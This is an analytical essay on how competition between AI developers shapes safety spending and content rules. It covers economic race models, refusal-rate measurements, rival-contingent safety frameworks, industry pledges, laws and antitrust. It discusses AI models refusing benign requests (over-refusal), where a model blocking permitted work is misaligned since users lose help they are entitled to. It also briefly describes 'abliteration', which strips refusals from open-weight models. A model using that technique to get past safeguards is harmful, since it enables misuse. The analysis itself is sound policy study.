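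If more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Once the market passes a critical size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would also hurt a firm that stayed out, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

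Giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI. It also makes AGI safer in a market below the critical size, because firms spend some of the extra resources on precautions, but more dangerous in a market above that size. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too.

The other study, *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), is a Toulouse School of Economics working paper about when to launch a product. It models two firms that can launch now or test for one period and launch later. The maker of a harmful product bears some liability but can withdraw the product. A firm that launches first keeps more than half the market if its rival follows.

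The numbers in this example are invented. A safe product earns $1 billion in each of two periods if one firm has the market to itself. There is a 10% chance that both firms' products are unsafe. That would bring $10 billion in liability, split equally if both firms had launched. Testing always reveals the problem. The first firm to launch keeps 80% of the market. The table shows one firm's expected profit over both periods.

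| This firm's choice | Rival tests first | Rival launches now |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | $620 million | $400 million |
| Test first | $450 million | $180 million |

Each firm does better by launching now, whatever its rival does, so both launch and each expects $400 million. If both had tested first, each would have expected $450 million. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom and find that it becomes more likely as the first firm's advantage grows and as the firms' products become more alike.

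Rivalry can also make firms launch too late. If tests are unreliable and the products are similar, each firm may wait for the other to launch and reveal whether the technology is safe. When harm is unlikely, the model tends to produce a race to the bottom. When harm is more likely, the firms in the model wait too long, and when it is very likely, neither would launch early even if they cooperated.

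The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they model different kinds of disaster. A firm can learn from a rival's faulty product only if it survives the fault, and in the Chicago model a catastrophe hits everyone. Other developers would survive most harm from looser content rules, so the Toulouse model is the better guide. Grok's scandal roughly fits that model, because other developers could watch the investigations and lawsuits without being subject to them. Axios reported that the episode alarmed investors while OpenAI was considering its own adult content, so one developer's permissiveness may have made OpenAI more cautious.

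The Toulouse model has only two firms, so it can't show how a third would change the result. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), an earlier paper by Mattias Polborn, who also worked on the Chicago study, suggests that a third might make developers more careful. In its model, each developer chooses how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make a developer stronger in a contest but raise the risk of a catastrophe for everybody. A lone developer would be the most careful. Two rivals would be the most reckless, because a small loosening is less likely to decide who wins when there are more of them.

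This effect depends on how much players want to win. Under Polborn's formula, if the gain from winning is half as large as the loss from a catastrophe, the temptation to loosen falls by about a quarter when the number of rivals rises from two to five. If the gain is ten times as large as the loss, the temptation rises by about a quarter instead. More competition can therefore make a race either more or less dangerous, and a regulator who broke up or merged AI companies based on one model could make things worse.

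The models also reach different conclusions about information. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when that risk is low, hold back without government orders when it is high, and could do either in between.

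Holding back becomes harder if firms can hide their progress, because a firm can then build a large lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals was dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once, so they can't respond to each other. AI developers change their rules often and can read each other's policies, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably closer to the real market on this point.

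### From safety spending to content rules

Polborn's model is the easiest to apply to content rules, because its players choose restrictions directly and impose them without using any resources. Its result is also the most pessimistic. The risk to everyone depends on the loosest player's restrictions, so a stricter player reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. Stricter players therefore loosen until all players have the same restrictions, and the most reckless player's preferences determine how loose those can be.

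AI developers haven't ended up with the same rules. Anthropic bans erotic chat, while SpaceXSI promotes it, so some of the model's assumptions must be wrong for content rules.

Looser rules can drive customers away as well as attract them. A strict developer can still prevent some harm while a lenient rival exists, because not every scammer will bother to switch. And the harm usually falls on outsiders, such as the person in a faked nude photograph, whereas all the players in Polborn's model suffer in the catastrophe.

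That last difference matters because fear of a shared disaster is the only thing that restrains the players in Polborn's model. Without that fear, each would remove every restriction. Developers who keep restrictions on content must therefore have other reasons, such as the risk of lawsuits, pressure from payment firms or cautious clients, or their own principles.

The models based on speed fit content rules even less well. In the Chicago study, a firm cuts safety to free resources for the race. Loosening a content rule may not free any resources, and OpenAI's adult-content plan needed extra engineering, so a developer in a hurry might leave its rules on erotica unchanged.

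### Evidence that developers copy each other

An experiment offers some support for the idea that carelessness spreads. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

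The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher. They found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups, and people's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. They then looked for other patterns among 338 participants and found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, with odds roughly 80% higher in the fullest analysis. Participants also tended to choose Unsafe more often when they were behind.

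The researchers looked for these patterns after their main predictions failed, so another experiment should test the patterns before anyone relies on them. The participants also had no lawyers or business clients, and no reputations to protect. But the result fits xAI's decision to loosen Grok's rules when Grok was far behind ChatGPT.

The best measurements of real models come from The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that campaigns for free expression. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) gave eight models the same 64 requests on contentious subjects, such as transgender athletes, the origin of COVID-19 and responsibility for the war in Ukraine. Of these requests, 24 were for the arguments behind a view and 40 were for a Facebook post promoting one. The think tank had run a smaller version of the test on three developers' models in February 2024.

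| Developer | Arguments answered, 2024 | Arguments answered, 2025 | Posts written, 2024 | Posts written, 2025 | All requests, 2024 | All requests, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% | 100% | 0% | 58% | 36% | 73% |
| Google | 70% | 100% | 33% | 85% | 46% | 91% |
| OpenAI | 100% | 100% | 56% | 68% | 71% | 80% |
| xAI | n/a | 100% | n/a | 100% | n/a | 100% |
| Meta | n/a | 100% | n/a | 93% | n/a | 95% |
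| Mistral AI | n/a | 100% | n/a | 93% | n/a | 95% |
| DeepSeek | n/a | 79% | n/a | 80% | n/a | 80% |
| Alibaba | n/a | 75% | n/a | 40% | n/a | 53% |

The three developers included in both tests all became more permissive, and the gap between the strictest and the loosest shrank from 35 percentage points to 18. Anthropic and Google, the two strictest, moved furthest. The change in the set of requests could explain OpenAI's rise of nine points, but it probably doesn't explain the larger rises at Anthropic and Google.

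We would expect this if strict developers were following lenient ones, but also if each had noticed that its own model refused too much. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues excluded requests for illegal material or anything that posed an existential risk, so most of the refusals they counted in 2024 were probably over-refusals. Google said it was trying to reduce refusals of benign requests, and OpenAI had introduced a training method meant to produce fewer outright refusals. Both companies had reason to do this even without a permissive rival, because users dislike refusals.

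The test can't separate these explanations. It has no comparison group of developers without permissive rivals, and the think tank didn't test Grok in 2024. Each model also got each request only once, in English, and might have answered differently on another try.

xAI went furthest in allowing sexual content, but OpenAI shelved its plan to follow, and Anthropic and Google still ban most of it. This is rough evidence that xAI's example is not leading other developers to loosen their rules in general. Developers loosened their rules most on lawful political argument, where a refusal annoys customers and an answer carries little legal risk.

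### Whether leniency about content means leniency about catastrophe

A developer could allow erotica and still guard carefully against biological weapons. Leniency about one might go with leniency about the other if managers dislike all restrictions, or if a company wants growth above all else and neglects both kinds of safeguard. xAI fits that description, since its model answered every contentious request in the 2025 test and its AI safety team was very small.

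The other developers don't fit it well. Alibaba's model was the strictest in the test, but every request for arguments that it refused concerned a subject sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre. Those refusals reflect Chinese censorship, so we can't infer from them whether the model would help someone culture a dangerous virus.

Changes over time point the other way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all answered more contentious requests in 2025 than in 2024, as the industry loosened its rules on political speech. But several companies also strengthened their protection against mass harm that year by adding safeguards against biological weapons, as Bengio and colleagues reported.

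On present evidence, a chatbot's willingness to write a rude joke or a partisan post is a poor guide to its developer's precautions against catastrophe. Eight developers are too few to establish a correlation, and nobody seems to have measured both kinds of leniency equally carefully.

Uncensored models are an exception. Someone who removes an open-weight model's refusals to write erotica may also remove its refusals to help with malware or weapons. That person may want only the first change, but anyone who downloads the altered model gets both.

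### Safety frameworks that refer to rivals

Leading developers have considered whether to lower their safeguards if a rival does. They discussed this in their safety frameworks, which set out what protections a dangerous model needs.

Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

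The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision. If a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, on the grounds that it would then add little to the total risk. It promised to acknowledge the total risk and to press the American government for regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

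The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework made adoption of its protections depend partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The reason given was that such protections benefit society fully only if they are widespread.

All three companies rely on something close to Polborn's reasoning, in which a strict player gives up its position without making anyone safer. This reasoning is strongest when one unsafe system is enough to cause the whole disaster, and weaker when each additional unsafe system helps more people do harm. If the first lenient model is obscure or hard to use, a second one from a company with a billion users could add a great deal of risk.

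The obvious objection is that every developer can use a rival's weaker safeguards as an excuse to lower its own. One lowers them slightly because of a rival, a third lowers its own because of both, and each step looks small. Armstrong and colleagues describe teams reaching equilibrium this way, each cutting safety a little in response to the others. Each developer also decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and has a commercial reason to conclude that they aren't.

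A defender could reply that a promise to stay strict whatever happens isn't believable, and that a conditional one may work better. Fudenberg and Koh show how the threat of a future race can persuade firms to hold back now. But the threat works only if the rival fears a race and each firm can see what the other is doing. That second condition makes OpenAI's promise of a public announcement more valuable than it might look.

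A strict developer also faces pressure beyond formal clauses. Choi and colleagues quote the resignation letter of Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026. Sharma wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most." Sharma doesn't say in the quoted passage whether those pressures came from rivals, but it suggests that people at a company can feel them long before the company changes a written rule.

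## How developers and governments could hold a common minimum

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that lets the company decide for itself whether a rival's weaker safeguards justify lowering its own. Developers could instead agree on a common minimum, a set of restrictions that all of them keep whatever their rivals do, or governments could impose one.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who then worked at OpenAI, explains why companies might fail to agree even if they all wanted to. It describes a collective action problem in which every company would be better off if all took care, but each expects to gain by taking less care. The paper mainly concerns companies that neglect safety work to finish sooner, but the reasoning can also apply to content rules.

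Suppose two developers both ban some use of their models. The table shows one developer's yearly profit, with invented figures.

| This developer's choice | Rival keeps the ban | Rival drops the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the ban | $100 million | $75 million |
| Drop the ban | $110 million | $90 million |

Each developer earns more by dropping the ban, whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop it and earn $90 million each, although they would have earned $100 million each if both had kept it.

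Now suppose a law adds an expected penalty of $12 million for dropping the ban. A developer that drops it earns $98 million if its rival keeps it and $78 million if its rival drops it too. It should keep the ban if it is more than 60% sure that its rival will. With a penalty of $20 million, it should keep the ban in either case, so it no longer needs to trust its rival.

The example assumes that developers lose money when they all drop the ban, perhaps because scandals put customers off. If each would earn $105 million instead, neither would want an agreement, however much the use harmed other people. Developers can agree to avoid a race they would all regret, but they have little reason to give up a use that profits them all and harms others, so preventing it usually takes a law.

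Some races are also good for the public. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which companies would like to end but customers enjoy. Competition to reduce over-refusals is similar. Developers could save money by all agreeing to refuse every question about drug doses, but a nurse with a legitimate question could not get an answer from any of their models.

### What makes cooperation easier

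Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate. They apply quite differently to different restrictions.

- High trust means that each developer expects the others to keep the rule. It is easier to build for public chatbots, because anyone can send a rival's model a forbidden request and see what happens. Government contracts are harder to check.
- Shared upside means that all developers gain a lot if all cooperate. They would all benefit from fewer scandals over sexual images of children, but there is less to gain from jointly refusing lawful erotica.
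- Low exposure means that a developer loses little by keeping the rule alone. ChatGPT kept growing without erotica, whereas Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business after refusing two military uses.
- Low advantage means that a developer gains little by breaking the agreement. Criminals probably pay too little to tempt a large developer, but erotic role-play could tempt a companion service.
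- Shared downside means that developers suffer too if nobody cooperates. An epidemic would hurt them along with everyone else, but a scam mostly hurts its victim.

By these tests, developers should find it easiest to agree on refusing help with biological weapons. Limits on military use look hardest to agree on, because one buyer can offer a large reward for breaking the agreement and punish a company that keeps it.

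Rival developers can build trust by testing each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this with their publicly available models in the summer of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found one OpenAI model, o3, better aligned with safety goals than its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable to simulated abuse. Anthropic's willingness to report a result in its competitor's favour suggests that it was not using the tests purely as advertising.

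### Pledges, joint action and laws

Voluntary schemes have worked better in some industries than in others. Askell and colleagues note that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect each other's practices, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. One possible reason is that the nuclear scheme has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose real sanctions.

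AI developers have several kinds of arrangement, and few of them have that kind of support.

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | Who checks | Cost of a breach | Harmful uses it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Companies and governments that signed | Outside evaluators, where "appropriate" | No set penalty | None specifically |
| Cryptography statement, December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Each company checks itself | No set penalty | Developing new attacks on widely used cryptography |
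| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | State officials | Up to $1 million per violation | None directly; mainly disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | State officials | Up to $1 million for a first violation | None directly; mainly disclosure |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers that offer models in the EU | European Commission | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None by name; developers must reduce serious risks |
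| US Take It Down Act, 2025 | People who publish images, and platforms that host them | Prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission | Fines or prison | Publishing sexual images of real people without consent |

French President Emmanuel Macron arranged the Paris Call, a declaration, on 9 November 2026. The text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. But Stanciuc counts six governments and ten companies in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), and notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Neither list includes SpaceX, whose AI company has promoted permissiveness most openly.

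Developers that signed the declaration promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build ways to shut models down. They also promised to support independent testing, but only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements," so a company that already allows little testing could argue that it has kept its word. The declaration emphasizes cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but doesn't mention fraud, surveillance or sexual images. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak.

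Anthropic and OpenAI made a narrower but more concrete commitment a month later. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

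Two close rivals announced this restriction on a harmful use together. It was an unusually easy case because the companies' own systems rely on the vulnerable cryptography, and neither would earn much by selling attacks on it. The statement gives outsiders no way to check the safeguards, and stricter safeguards could block cryptographers whose legitimate work is trying to break codes.

The state laws have penalties but leave most decisions about content to the developer. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50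 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Faked nude photographs and ordinary scams fall far below that threshold.

Disclosure can still discourage a race, because rivals can see what a developer has promised and a state can penalise it for breaking the promise. But a developer can comply by publishing weak rules and following them. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as well as disclosure, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

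The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess, disclose and reduce serious risks. A separate part of the act bans certain uses, such as some forms of social scoring. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine model developers. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million. But the act doesn't apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it would not have settled Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

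The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish a sexual image of a real person without their consent, including an image made with AI, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. It doesn't ban the tools that make them. SpaceX is exposed to the law because it owns X, where people posted images made with Grok, but a company that only supplied an image model might not be.

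### When competitors agree on what not to sell

American antitrust law, chiefly the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement not to sell something takes a choice away from customers, so it may be illegal even if it is well intended. In 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court struck down a professional rule against competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe work, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable.

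In a similar dispute in September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company for allegedly agreeing to slow down AI development. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they built their complaint from public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs say the slowdown could harm paid subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

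A subscriber could make the same complaint about an agreement to refuse lawful erotica. An agreement to refuse requests for malware would probably be much safer legally, because a court has little reason to protect competition in helping criminals. One to refuse attack code would be harder to defend, because security testers would lose a lawful service.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the administration's hostile response. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can already do more than this debate suggests, because existing law offers several routes with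 different degrees of protection and oversight. In November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether current law is enough or agencies should give clearer guidance.

Even without an antitrust exemption, each developer can independently decide to copy a restriction it reads in a rival's policy. Developers can also lobby together for legislation, which American antitrust law generally allows. Once a law requires every developer to refuse the same request, they no longer need a private agreement.

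### Objections to common rules

Common rules could suppress lawful speech. When developers' rules differ, someone who wants an explicit story about two adults can look for a more lenient service. If all developers adopted the strictest company's rule, that choice would disappear. Developers would also feel less pressure to correct over-refusals, because dissatisfied customers would get the same answer everywhere. This is a good reason to limit a common minimum to clearly harmful uses and leave erotica and political argument out of it.

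A common rule could also be wrong. Askell and colleagues warn that regulators who can't measure a system's risks may be too strict or too lenient, and that badly designed regulation can increase danger. If a law required every model to refuse questions about how viruses spread, the CDC's disease experts would lose a useful tool, while a determined attacker could turn to an uncensored model. Having only one rule would also make it harder for researchers to discover that a different one worked better.

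Lawmakers can reduce this risk by writing rules that expire on a set date unless renewed, and by giving verified professionals more access. Common rules can also make a company less restrictive, as when the video game industry's shared age ratings made it easier for Nintendo to permit violent games.

The third worry is that common rules would protect large companies from smaller competitors. Compliance that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion but 40% from one that earns $50 million. New York's $500 million threshold avoids much of this problem. But permissive developers often occupy small niches, so a law that exempts small companies also exempts many of the services most likely to permit harmful uses. A ban on a specific harmful act, such as publishing intimate images without consent, can apply to companies of every size without requiring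 them to write long reports.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei published an outline for federal legislation on 30 November 2026, as Democrats prepared to take control of Congress in January, as Stanton reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five elements:

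1. Developers would have to assess their models' risks.
2. Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company.
4. Speed limits would prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of building their successors.
5. Government and industry would pace the most advanced development as a whole.

Under the plan, government could block risky training, and a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

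These proposals mainly address catastrophic risks, so they would do little about erotica or everyday fraud. The evaluators could be useful more widely, because with access like an employee's they could see whether a company enforces its rules. Customers can test a public chatbot, but they can't see how often the company ignores reports of abuse. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compared the idea to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic has since voluntarily begun working with such evaluators.

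Amodei also argues that companies can start a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because they attract talent. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence. The effect is plausible for practices that engineers care about, but it would not influence a nudify site that needs only a few staff and another developer's model.

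Critics call the plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this charge after the November essay, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Sacks had already said that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He also suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which drew new attention to AI reform, was "orchestrated", according to Hallas' *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026).

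People who want regulation share some of this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but he doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But Karpf points out that Anthropic is ahead in that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown could preserve its lead.

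Anthropic's interest in the rules is a reason to examine them closely, but it doesn't show that they are bad. A requirement for outside testing would bind Anthropic as much as its rivals, and a small company could meet it cheaply if the government paid for the tests. Limits on the pace of development deserve more suspicion, because they could help whichever company was ahead when they took effect. Congress could require the testing without imposing the limits.

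### Open-weight models and foreign developers

No agreement among leading developers can bind everyone who downloads an open-weight model. In the Paris Call, developers acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a technique that removes refusals by altering the part of a model that produces them. They also want to preserve the benefits of open weights, but they set no specific rule for addressing the risk while doing so.

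Those benefits include freedom from the developers' own restrictions. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that open weights are the only way for an AI system to truly belong to its user. Banning open weights would therefore deprive lawful users of their main protection against overly strict rules, while also closing off the easiest way for criminals to avoid sensible rules.

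Foreign developers also limit what agreements can achieve. China, which produces the best open-weight models, did not sign the Paris Call. Askell and colleagues add that AI companies can move to another country to escape strict rules. Some Chinese developers may still be willing to cooperate. Jie Tang, the founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines as an individual, though this doesn't bind the company.

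A partial agreement can still delay the harms that require the most capable models. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones. A delay of that length could give Anthropic and OpenAI enough time to replace the vulnerable cryptography in their own systems, a job they plan to finish in the first half of 2027. But organisations that take longer would remain exposed.

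Astral Codex Ten argues against banning open weights for now, predicting that governments will act quickly after the first serious attack. This argument is more convincing for hacking, which is frequent and usually causes repairable damage. Bioterrorism is so rare that models could become far more dangerous before anyone used one in an attack, as Astral Codex Ten acknowledges. For biological weapons, a six-month delay helps only if governments use it to prepare.

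A partial agreement can also prevent harm that people cause only when it is easy. Many people who asked Grok to undress a stranger on X would probably not have searched for a nudify site, paid an unknown operator and uploaded the photograph. Restrictions on the largest services would stop these casual users, even though determined ones could go elsewhere.

A common minimum would do much less against scam messages, because free models already write well enough to deceive people. It would also do little to prevent a government from using AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons, since the government needs only one capable and willing supplier.
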